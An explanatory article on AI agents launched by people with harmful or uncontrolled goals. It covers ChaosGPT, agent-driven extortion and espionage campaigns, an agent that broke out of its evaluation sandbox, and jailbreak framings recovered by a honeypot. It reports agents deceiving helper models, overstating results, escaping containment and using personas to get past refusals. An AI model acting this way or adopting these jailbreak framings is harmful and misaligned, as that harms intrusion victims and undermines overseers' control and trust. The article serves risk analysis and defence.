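# Human-launched autonomous agents as the likeliest early rogue AI

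## What a human-launched rogue agent is

A human-launched rogue agent is an AI agent that someone deliberately starts with a harmful goal or without intending to keep control of it. That person writes the agent's goal and supplies its accounts and money. The best-known early case is ChaosGPT, which its creator instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity and which came nowhere near doing so. Since then, criminals and at least one group with suspected state backing have used agents to break into computer systems, and a few developers have built agents meant to earn enough money online to cover their own running costs.

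A human-launched rogue agent gets its harmful or reckless purpose from a person, so it doesn't have to escape anyone's control to pursue it. In the more familiar picture of a rogue AI, the system escapes makers who tried to keep it within limits. The damage may look the same to the victim, but the human source of the purpose changes what defenders can look for and how soon they should expect trouble.

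### Model, harness and operator

Such an agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model can only produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "Agent = model + harness" as the most popular definition, and compares it to Newton's second law because both formulas are useful even though neither defines its terms.

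The harness gives the model a text, called the context, that contains the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model only reads and writes text, so it acts by including requests in its output in an agreed format, such as a request to search the literature. The harness carries out each request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete or somebody stops the loop.

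The requests go to tools, which *Sapien* (2026), a paper on security rules for agents, divides into functions that gather information, such as reading an email, and functions that have effects in the world, such as making a bank transfer. With a browser, a command line and a payment account, a model that could otherwise only write text can rent a server and pay for it. None of this requires custom software. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that anyone can download, carries out everyday errands described in plain language, and a harness of that sort works just as well for a harmful goal, as long as the model does not refuse.

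The operator is the person or group that launches the agent and supplies its goal, accounts and money. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the operator as the party that builds and deploys the agent, holds the account with the model's vendor, and controls the agent's objectives, instructions and tools. Someone who downloads a ready-made harness and types one sentence into it is also an operator.

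Most operators of capable agents use a model that a vendor hosts. Every call passes through the vendor's computers and is recorded against an account, so the vendor can search its logs and cut the agent off. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model themselves, and then no provider can switch it off. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report of 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. However, many people rent these models from hosting companies, which also have accounts and logs.

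The last setting is approval, which fixes how often the harness stops to ask a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures autonomy this way, from agents that pause at frequent checkpoints to agents that act without them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent call for a human whenever its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the next action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. But the operator controls these settings and can turn them off. When researchers at Palisade Research tested whether models could break into servers and copy themselves there, they ran the open-weight models in "YOLO mode", which skips command approval (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

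An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can plan, use tools and act without a person approving each step. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise defines agents as systems that pursue complex goals with "only limited human oversight".

### Intention and steering

The word "rogue" is less settled. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Yoshua Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. His definition depends on how much harm the system could do, regardless of whether a human or the AI initiated it. ChaosGPT was far too weak to qualify. Air and colleagues instead reserve "rogue AI agents" for agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, and call the deliberately launched kind "AI worms", however dangerous they may be.

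A human-launched rogue agent is one that someone deliberately launches to go rogue, and it counts as rogue even if it is too weak to do much. An unintended rogue agent breaks the limits of its task even though its operator wanted something else.

To classify a case, we ask what the operator intended and whether the operator still steers the agent. Steering means approving steps, correcting the agent's course, or at least watching it and being able to stop it. The operator may have intended harm, intended only to give up control, or intended neither. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists several motives for letting an agent go without wishing anyone harm, including the beliefs that AI development should go as fast as possible and that AI systems deserve rights or autonomy.

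| What the operator intended | The operator still steers | The operator no longer steers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Supervised criminal tool: a thief approves each break-in | Fire-and-forget criminal agent: a fraudster gives it a list of victims and walks away |
| Giving up control, but no particular harm | Half-released agent: its maker calls it free, yet pays for its server and could stop it | Agent released to live by itself: it has to earn the money for its own server |
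| Neither | Agent that strays from an ordinary task with staff at hand: a shopkeeping agent sells stock below cost | Agent that strays unattended: a test agent breaks out and attacks another company |

The shopkeeper is a real case. The AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run a small office vending machine at a profit. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the agent found suppliers for the drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes at a loss and gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them. It once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and ordered live fish. Nobody had intended this behavior, and the losses were trivial.

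In a far more serious case in 2026, an agent under evaluation at OpenAI got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chocron and colleagues cite the agent as one whose effective objectives diverged from its assigned mission.

A human-launched rogue agent, in the strict sense, is either a criminal agent that someone launches and then leaves to run unsupervised, or an agent released to survive on its own. Supervised criminal tools fall outside this definition, but they are similar, and much of the evidence about what harmful agents can do comes from them. Unintended rogue agents are included for comparison, to judge which kind is likely to come first.

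### Disputed borders

When a criminal closely supervises an agent, the agent is a tool and its use is ordinary misuse. But supervision comes in degrees. An operator may approve every command, approve only new targets, or check in once a day, and there is no particular point on that scale at which a tool becomes a rogue agent. Chocron and colleagues mention an espionage campaign in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets. The operators clearly acted intentionally, but which column of the table the campaign belongs in depends on how often they intervened.

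Existing classifications handle human-launched rogue agents badly because most sort by a single question. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) adopts Hayward and Maas's scheme, which separates crimes with AI, where it is a tool, from crimes by AI, where its autonomy lets it act as an intermediary. (A third class covers crimes against AI, such as corrupting a model's training data.) A fraud agent whose operator has stopped watching fits both of the first two classes. According to IISD's summary, the International AI Safety Report lists malicious use under one heading and possible loss of control under another, as a kind of malfunction. An agent that someone maliciously releases from control fits both.

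Two surveys of AI risk with Dan Hendrycks as lead author classify human-launched rogue agents differently. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues discussed ChaosGPT and "unleashing AI agents" in their chapter on malicious use, and kept a separate chapter, "Rogue AIs", for the difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead puts unleashed agents under loss of control, and distinguishes three ways this can happen: structurally, as society hands over more and more decisions; by accident; and intentionally, when a rogue actor sets an AI loose to do harm. The later classification seems better for this subject because it includes losses of control that a single person can cause on purpose.

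The line between human-launched and unintended rogue agents is also unclear. People start every agent, including the one that broke into Hugging Face, so the distinction has to depend on whether the operator intended the harm or intended to give up control. Some laboratory experiments are still hard to classify. In the Palisade experiment, the researchers wrote a harmful-looking goal and gave it to an agent in one prompt. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention, the agent broke into three more machines in turn and started a working copy of itself on each. The targets were the researchers' own servers, set up to be vulnerable. Air and colleagues kept the ability to stop the agent and ended the run after the third machine, and nobody outside was harmed. If a copy had escaped, it would have been an unintended rogue agent, even though it was pursuing the goal its operators gave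 it.

An operator's intention is also hard to judge from outside. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company's agent whose task is to keep customers from cancelling. It finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. A customer who receives those messages cannot tell this agent from one launched to harass people. Classifying the case requires finding the operator first. Agents whose operators stay hidden tend to remain unclassified, so the confirmed human-launched cases will mostly be those whose operators could be identified. If such operators look easy to find, this selection bias may be part of the reason.

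### The claim about what comes first

Human-launched agents are of interest because of the claim that they will do harm in the world before agents that go astray on their own. Bengio gave an early version of this claim when he wrote that the fastest route to a rogue AI is a person who builds one intentionally. In the fuller version, the early agents have modest capability and rely on a person to provide accounts and money and to help when something breaks. They also leave public traces, such as posts, payments or network traffic, and have identifiable operators who can be warned or arrested. If all this is true, defenders can learn from the first rogue agents with fairly little harm done, because those agents will be weak and visible. But an agent may have only some of these features. For example, it could be weak but have an untraceable operator, or leave traces everywhere but be highly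 capable.

How useful the lesson is depends on the response window, the time in which defenders can still stop an agent before it does serious or irreversible harm. For an agent that empties bank accounts, the window closes when the money can no longer be recovered. For one that copies itself, it closes when there are more copies than anyone can track down. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay about agents that spread by copying a few small text files, argues that defenders might well suppress a population of such agents early on but find it much harder, or impossible, later.

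Defenders lose whatever time the agent runs unnoticed, which may be most of the time they have to stop it. In the Palisade experiments, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because their targets had none of the defensive layers that a real company's servers would have, but a wide gap would remain even after a large correction.

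A victim can block an agent from its own systems without knowing whose it is. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its systems while OpenAI was separately looking into odd activity in its own evaluation, and nobody knew where the attacker had come from until the two investigations met. Attribution, which means establishing which person or group is behind an agent, becomes urgent when an agent blocked by one victim can move on to the next, because somebody then has to reach the operator, or the vendor whose model the agent is calling, in time to stop it.

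## What ChaosGPT did in 2023

In April 2023, ChaosGPT's anonymous operator recorded the agent at work, posted the video on YouTube and linked to a Twitter account in the agent's name. The agent looked up nuclear weapons, failed to persuade another model to help it, and posted threats that hardly anyone read at first, but it did no known harm.

### Auto-GPT and continuous mode

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, an open-source harness for OpenAI's GPT models. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the small Edinburgh software company Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub on 30 March 2023, as Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, Auto-GPT was meant to develop a business idea and carry it out step by step. Within a week of the upload,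 ChaosGPT's operator had given the same software a different goal.

A run begins when the user types in a name for the agent, a description of its character and a list of goals. Auto-GPT inserts these into a long preset message to the model. Weng (2023) printed the whole message, as of June 2023, in an overview of agents built on language models. The message contains instructions to make decisions without asking the user for help and to prefer simple strategies "with no legal complications". It also lists twenty commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing a file, running a program and starting a helper agent.

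The model must answer in a fixed format with separate fields for its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work and one command. Auto-GPT carries out the command, and the model writes a new plan based on the result. The agent breaks tasks that are too large to do at once into smaller ones and works through those (*DANA*, 2024). The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so the standing message states that the model's short-term memory holds about 4,000 words and that it should save anything important to files. Auto-GPT could also store material in an outside database and look it up later.

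Auto-GPT normally stops after each action. According to its instructions, the user can then approve the next command, approve a set number of commands in advance, give the model feedback or quit. Continuous mode removes this stop. The project's user guide advises against the mode because an agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Unless the user steps in, the run continues until the model reports its task complete, which is unlikely to happen if the task is to destroy humanity.

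AutoGPT, the harness that ran ChaosGPT, has lasted much longer than ChaosGPT did. In March 2026, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* still listed AutoGPT among the most widely used open-source agents, with more than 180,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks.

### Two videos and a Twitter account

The first video went up on 5 April 2023, according to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes. It lasts about 25 minutes and opens with a notice that continuous mode is on, followed by the standard warning against using it. Then come five goals, each with an explanation, which Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) reproduced. In short, they are:

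1. Destroy humanity, which the AI regards as a threat to itself and to the planet.
2. Establish global dominance by accumulating as much power and as many resources as possible.
3. Cause chaos and destruction, for amusement or as an experiment.
4. Control humanity through manipulation, using social media and other channels to brainwash followers.
5. Attain immortality by continuing to exist, replicate and evolve.

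In its first output, the agent wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Futurism quotes the plan that followed, which was to search Google for such weapons, write an article about the results, and work the weapons into its long-term planning. In the field for criticism, the agent wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents.

The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961 and the most powerful weapon anyone has detonated. ChaosGPT recorded the finding and decided to tweet about it to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. It also started a helper agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper answered that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the helper and instruct it to ignore its programming. This didn't work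 either, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

ChaosGPT's Twitter account posted two tweets fifteen minutes apart on the morning of 5 April. In one, it asked what would happen if the agent got a Tsar Bomba. In the other, it called human beings destructive and selfish and said that "we must eliminate them" before they did more harm to the planet. When Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* came out on 7 April, those tweets were the agent's only effect on the world, and the account had 19 followers.

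A second video, "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message", appeared around 9 April, the date of the agent's replies to commenters, which it announced in the video. By then the agent had reviewed its goals and picked the one that looked most achievable, controlling humanity through manipulation. It planned to study the comments on its earlier tweets, answer them in a way that would win supporters, research manipulation techniques, and hide its true intentions. It then tweeted that the masses are easily swayed, with hashtags for domination and control. It told one commenter that humanity was doomed and another, who had apparently been more polite, that they could expect a reward "under our rule". Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* reported that the account had around 2,600 followers and fewer than a hundred likes per tweet.

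How the experiment ended is poorly documented. The account had passed 7,000 followers by the time IFLScience wrote about it. Twitter banned it, according to a user in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, who gave no date or official reason. The user thought the ban was undeserved because an agent that publishes its secret reasoning is at least transparent. Know Your Meme's timeline stops with the tweets of 9 April, and the experiment seems to have ended without an announcement. Another forum user doubted that the agent was still running, since anyone could run Auto-GPT on a laptop and the agent would stop when the laptop was off.

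### Which model it ran on

Accounts differ on which model did the planning. The Decoder states that it was GPT-3.5, accessed through OpenAI's official API. Futurism attributes ChaosGPT to a user behind an attempt to make GPT-4 autonomous, and Hendrycks and colleagues imply that it used GPT-4 when they date the case by that model's release. Neither of these last two accounts is good evidence of which model this run used. Futurism's wording about making GPT-4 autonomous is the Auto-GPT project's slogan, which appeared on its GitHub page regardless of which model a user chose.

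Some of the confusion probably comes from Auto-GPT's ordinary use of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. According to Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's own description from that April, GPT-4 generated text and GPT-3.5 stored and summarized files. The standing message that Weng printed also lists GPT-3.5 helpers for simple tasks. The helper that refused to research weapons was one of these standard helpers, so its use of GPT-3.5 is no evidence of which model ran the agent that started it.

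The software had a switch for using GPT-3.5 alone, so The Decoder may be right. But the same article describes Auto-GPT as a program for models like GPT-3.5, which suggests that its author was not distinguishing carefully between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Descriptions of the video's opening mention continuous mode but not the GPT-3.5 switch, and the operator's note under the video mentions only a modified Auto-GPT and OpenAI's official interface. GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 helpers is the likelier arrangement, but it remains unconfirmed.

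How much we can learn from ChaosGPT's failure depends on which model did the planning. If it was GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model could get no further than searching and tweeting. If it was GPT-3.5, a better model was already available and the operator hadn't used it.

### What was staged and what the agent chose

Much of what made the video alarming came from the operator or from Auto-GPT. The operator wrote the goals and cast the model as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The fourth goal named social media as the means of manipulation, so the agent needed little initiative to choose Twitter. The monologue, in which ChaosGPT explains each scheme before attempting it, came from Auto-GPT's reply format, which would have produced the same headings for an agent preparing a podcast.

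The Decoder noticed that ChaosGPT intended to manipulate people only within the law, though its goal was human extinction. The standing message probably explains this too. It told every Auto-GPT agent to avoid legal complications, at least in the June version, and ChaosGPT appears to have followed this instruction along with the other one.

Other steps came from the model. Nobody told it to look for the most destructive weapon first, or to deceive the helper after the helper refused. It also dropped nuclear weapons in favor of manipulation after comparing its goals with its means, which was sensible. Still, a model trained on a lot of fiction about evil machines can draw on that fiction when someone asks it to play one. Vice called the output an echo of science fiction and social media, and a user in the *ChaosGPT* thread said the agent was making all the classic mistakes of a villain.

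ChaosGPT's main model went along with a role and some goals in an ordinary prompt, and the one explicit attempt to talk a model out of a refusal failed. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters", which makes what happened sound more technical than it was.

How the tweets reached Twitter is less clear. The tools shown in the first video were for browsing the web, reading and writing files, communicating with other GPT agents, and running code. There was no command for tweeting, although Auto-GPT had one by June. The operator may have added such a command or copied the agent's words to Twitter by hand. If the operator copied them, a person was carrying out the agent's only actions that anyone else could see.

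We also don't know how much control the operator gave up. Continuous mode let the program act without approval, but the operator was presumably watching the screen while recording it and could have stopped the program at any moment. The operator therefore probably kept a minimal form of control during the recorded session. They also may not have intended any harm; one forum user thought it was obviously a joke. ChaosGPT counts as a human-launched rogue agent mainly because of the goal it received, and it is a borderline case on both intention and control.

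### Why it failed

ChaosGPT was told to destroy humanity but had no means of doing so. It could search, write files, run code and get messages onto Twitter, but it had no weapons, no money of its own and no people willing to act for it. It wrote that destroying humanity might take power and resources it didn't have. Every step also cost the operator money, because OpenAI charged for each call to the model. Significant Gravitas warned users that Auto-GPT was expensive to run and told them to set spending limits. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk from such agents was accidentally running up a large bill with OpenAI.

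More money would probably not have helped much, because the planning was so weak. The plan went from a Google search to an article to "strategies" for using the weapons, and none of this would have brought the agent closer to having one. Weng found the same weakness in the agents of that time generally. They had trouble planning over a long history and changing a plan when something unexpected went wrong. In a small example of this, ChaosGPT tried once to deceive its helper, failed, and returned to what it had been doing before.

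Agents of this period also tended to loop. An agent that loses track of its earlier steps may keep repeating an action that gives the same result. Weng describes experiments in which Shinn and Labash had their software detect runs of identical actions with identical results. In AlfWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores by typing commands, these loops were a more common failure than inefficient planning. Nobody reported that ChaosGPT got stuck on a single command, but it went from searching to posting and back to searching, and in the second video it ended up with much the same two tools as in the first.

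Hendrycks and colleagues also note that ChaosGPT could not hack computers or survive and spread, abilities that some later agents would have. OpenAI could have stopped it by closing one account. But Nathan Benaich, a technology investor, told Kahn that agents might in future run on free open-source models as capable as GPT-4.

### Which of the four features it showed

ChaosGPT had modest capabilities and depended on human support for nearly everything, even publicity. Its account had 19 followers when the press first noticed it and thousands soon afterwards. The news coverage explains this growth better than the agent's skill at manipulation does.

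ChaosGPT left many public traces, but only because its operator published them for an audience. We can't infer from this that an agent trying to hide would be as easy to detect.

Vice described ChaosGPT's operator only as an anonymous programmer, and nobody appears to have named them publicly since. OpenAI, YouTube and Twitter each had an account that was linked to the operator in some way. There is no sign that any of these companies tried to identify the operator, but together they probably could have if the agent had done real damage.

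## How criminal and state operators run autonomous agents

In the summer of 2025, two years after ChaosGPT, a criminal used an agent to steal medical and financial records and write the ransom notes. By then, agents could break into real computer systems. It is harder to judge how dangerous they were by themselves, because their operators always did some of the work, and how much they did varied widely from case to case.

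Agents that work inside a victim's network are still a small part of criminals' use of AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 percent of the account holders used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a network. The sample includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in some detail, so the shares among all criminals may differ.

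The cases below are ordered roughly from least to most autonomous. The order can only be rough because an agent may run without anyone's approval and still have very little to decide.

### GTG-2002: extortion under a person's direction

A criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code for extortion. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), this person may have hit at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than encrypting them until the victim paid, as traditional ransomware does.

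The operator wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude Code to use in every session. The file set out preferred methods, how to rank victims, and a cover story that the operator was testing networks under official support contracts. In a session summary that Anthropic recreated for publication, the operator had also supplied the means of access to a company's systems and turned off the harness's requests for confirmation.

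The agent made many of the decisions within these instructions. It scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, chose how to get into a network, and picked which data to take. It then read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher. In another of Anthropic's recreated examples, the agent drew up a "profit plan" that compared blackmailing a victim organization, selling its data, and blackmailing its larger donors one by one.

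Even so, a person was running the campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published three months later, describes humans as still "very much in the loop" in this earlier operation. GTG-2002 therefore used an unusually capable but supervised criminal tool. The thefts succeeded, but Anthropic does not say whether any victim paid. The company banned the accounts, which ended the operation on its own platform, and then began building a detector for similar activity.

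### GTG-1002: espionage with approval points

A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group left much more of the work to the agent in its espionage campaign. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and labeled the group GTG-1002. The roughly thirty targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The operators built their own software around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. The software recorded results as they came in, adapted the next requests and moved the campaign from one phase to the next. Nearly all its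 hacking tools were open-source programs that security testers use every day.

The work stopped for human approval at three kinds of decision:

- whether to go from studying a target to breaking in;
- whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network;
- which data to take and keep.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and pattern of the requests, which at times came at several per second, far too fast for a person to make. In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. In another, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Even with the shortest time for Claude and the longest for the person, the person accounts for a seventh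 of the total time in each example.

But the share of the work that the operators did is a poor measure of their control. They made the most important decisions in those few minutes, and the attack was not meant to continue without their approval. Anthropic calls this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That fairly describes the labor, but the operators still directed the attack, so GTG-1002 also belongs with the supervised tools.

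The operators had reason to keep checking Claude's work because it often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If nobody checks, an agent that records a false password as working may base its next several hours of work on it.

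A handful of the intrusions succeeded, including some at major technology companies and government agencies. There are signs that the group then passed its access to other teams. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

Most of this relies on Anthropic's own account. Commenters on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), which reposted the company's summary, discussed a complaint that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. One commenter replied that the attackers had mostly used open-source tools. That only partly answers the complaint, because the internet addresses they attacked from would still have been useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does include such addresses for several later operations.

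The campaign stood out because software chained ordinary steps into a whole operation. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques from a standard catalog of attack methods, fewer than several actors they rated low-risk. A similar campaign soon followed in Mexico. The security company Trend Micro found leaked conversations between an operator and an agent. According to these conversations, the two compromised six government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026.

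### "knaithe": one instruction and no break-in

An operator known as "knaithe" gave an agent much more freedom but achieved much less with it. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, described the case in July 2026. It places the operator in Zhuhai, China, and its researchers believe the person works independently of any state, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The operator used Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and sent the agent orders through the messaging app Telegram. The operator had also given it prepared instructions for some kinds of attack and a search service for finding internet-connected machines. Unit 42 recovered one instruction from the operator for the session of 7 May 2026. There may have been others, but the agent did everything else recorded in the surviving log.

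The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code, found 84 installations and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it needed a setting that this installation didn't have. The agent noted that the chance of success with Langflow was probably zero and decided to look for a flaw that affected more machines.

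The agent then compared ten families of products by how many installations were online, searched for popular attack code, and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. There were 647,017 installations of n8n worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, checked around 40, and found three with vulnerable versions. When it reread the attack code, it noticed that the attack required a web form that anyone could use without logging in, but all the forms it had found required a login. The log ends after the agent scanned more than fifty other machines without finding an open form.

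Unlike the looping agents of 2023, this agent gave up on a hopeless target for a sound reason and kept its search small enough to be affordable. But it chose n8n because its flaw had the highest severity score and the attack code was popular, and only later checked what the attack needed. A careful human attacker would probably have read the code first.

Unit 42 concludes that the agent narrowly failed, because less secure settings would have let it in. This is true of the machines the agent tried, but attacks often depend on such settings, and an agent that checks for them late will waste many attempts.

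Meanwhile, the same person was successfully attacking other systems by hand. They stole data from three organizations, ran commands on 11 servers, and pursued a government body in Malaysia for several days. This suggests that the person was a better attacker than the agent, but it is not a controlled comparison. The manual attacks exploited different flaws in different products, and we have only one autonomous session to compare them with.

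The agent also exposed its operator. It responded to a Telegram command by starting a file server in the operator's home folder, when it should have used a folder containing only the files to be shared. Anyone who found the server could read the operator's attack scripts, target lists, agent logs and passwords for AI services. The operator had been careful in other ways, emptying folders of attack code after use and limiting what one of the AI tools stored. Unit 42 points out that manual work would not have left this evidence.

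The operator had also tried American models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had already disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. This had little effect on the main agent, which ran on DeepSeek. In the recorded session, the targets' own settings prevented a break-in.

### Thailand's finance ministry: unattended, with little to decide

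Hermes Agent turned up again that July, on a Hong Kong server that someone was using to attack Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, found that the operator had left three folders on the server open to the internet. The folders contained 585 files, including some of the agent's logs. The operator had turned off approval by putting Hermes in "YOLO mode".

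The operator had prepared thoroughly. The folders held stolen passwords, scripts written for particular ministry systems, and dozens of copies of a custom program called Hades, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. The operator had also hidden a small program on one of the ministry's web servers that would run commands sent to it. Hunt.io and Diachenko could not tell how the operator first got in.

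Five log files record the agent's actions. It looked for ways to gain higher privileges on a ministry machine, listed the services running there, and searched folders belonging to the Permanent Secretary's office, where it found personnel records going back to 2012. At one point, it seems to have produced more output than the server could handle.

The logs don't fully support Hunt.io and Diachenko's claim that the attack was "largely driven" by Hermes. They show the agent exploring systems that the operator could already reach, and in at least one case the operator had told it which folder to search. The agent may also have helped write the attack scripts, but the logs don't show this. So the agent needed no approval but had far less to decide than knaithe's agent, which chose its own targets.

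The operator compromised several of the ministry's systems. There is no evidence that any documents left the network, though the intrusion still seemed to be in progress when Hunt.io captured the files. Hunt.io and Diachenko notified the Thai authorities on 15 July, who acknowledged the warning the same day. It is unclear whether this ended the intrusion.

### The agent in Symantec's honeypot

The agent whose instructions give it the most freedom has not been seen in operation. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot that looked like an AI model its owner had forgotten to protect. Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that attackers took it for a real model and sent it their complete instructions.

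These instructions told the model to search the internet for targets, break in through common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It was told to keep moving on to new targets for up to 100,000 steps without asking for human approval. The operators called this "Skynet" mode, after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. They gave the model descriptions of about 74 tools, including a set for controlling a network of infected machines.

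Much of the text was meant to keep the model from refusing. One part presented reading password files as ordinary software development. Another cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator, for whom any refusal would be a betrayal. ChaosGPT's character, by contrast, was a villain.

The honeypot recorded the instructions and never executed the tools. The figure of 100,000 is therefore a limit that the operators wrote down, and doesn't measure how many steps the agent could complete. A real model might have refused at once, got stuck after fifty steps, or infected a great many machines. A day later, the honeypot received a request from a different address to decode a hidden command. The command would have installed mining software and seemed to have been written for camera servers, but Symantec did not run it either.

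*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the researchers found no new attack techniques but thought that combining so many in one agent would lower the skill an attacker needs. This is plausible, but it depends on the agent working as written. If it does, it is the clearest example here of a fire-and-forget criminal agent.

### Stealing access to models

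To avoid paying for a model, the operators of the Symantec agent had their software look for models that other people had left open to the internet and use them to plan its attacks. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Attackers can also steal an API key, the string of characters that identifies a paying customer to a vendor. Most of the more than 127,000 requests that reached Symantec's honeypot came from attackers looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files.

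According to Anthropic, a criminal with a stolen key can resell it, use computing power at someone else's expense, and make the activity look like the legitimate owner's. Criminals therefore search for keys in published code, phone apps and websites, and a market of brokers and fraudulent resellers has developed to trade them. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and also stole their login details.

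Banning an account stopped GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 from using Claude, but it works less well against stolen access. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys and mixed its requests with those of the keys' owners. The vendor could still see this traffic, but under the owners' names. If a hijacked model runs on its owner's machine, there may be no vendor to see the traffic. In a related case, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers suspect a group linked to China of breaking into cloud systems and installing an open-weight model there, out of sight of any AI company.

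Theft also shifts the expense of running an agent to the victims, though the operator still has to find the first model or key. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal labeled GTG-50020 stole keys from an AI vendor and switched to them automatically to continue the attacks. The same criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but every attempt to reach it failed.

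### Larger results in 2026

In the cases above, agents achieved less when their operators left them more alone. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 stole data under supervision, knaithe's agent broke into nothing, and Symantec's honeypot did not let the agent try. Other cases from 2026 don't fit this pattern.

Google's researchers described a criminal group whose system of several agents collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News that criminals would be drawn to attacks too fast for defenders to respond to.

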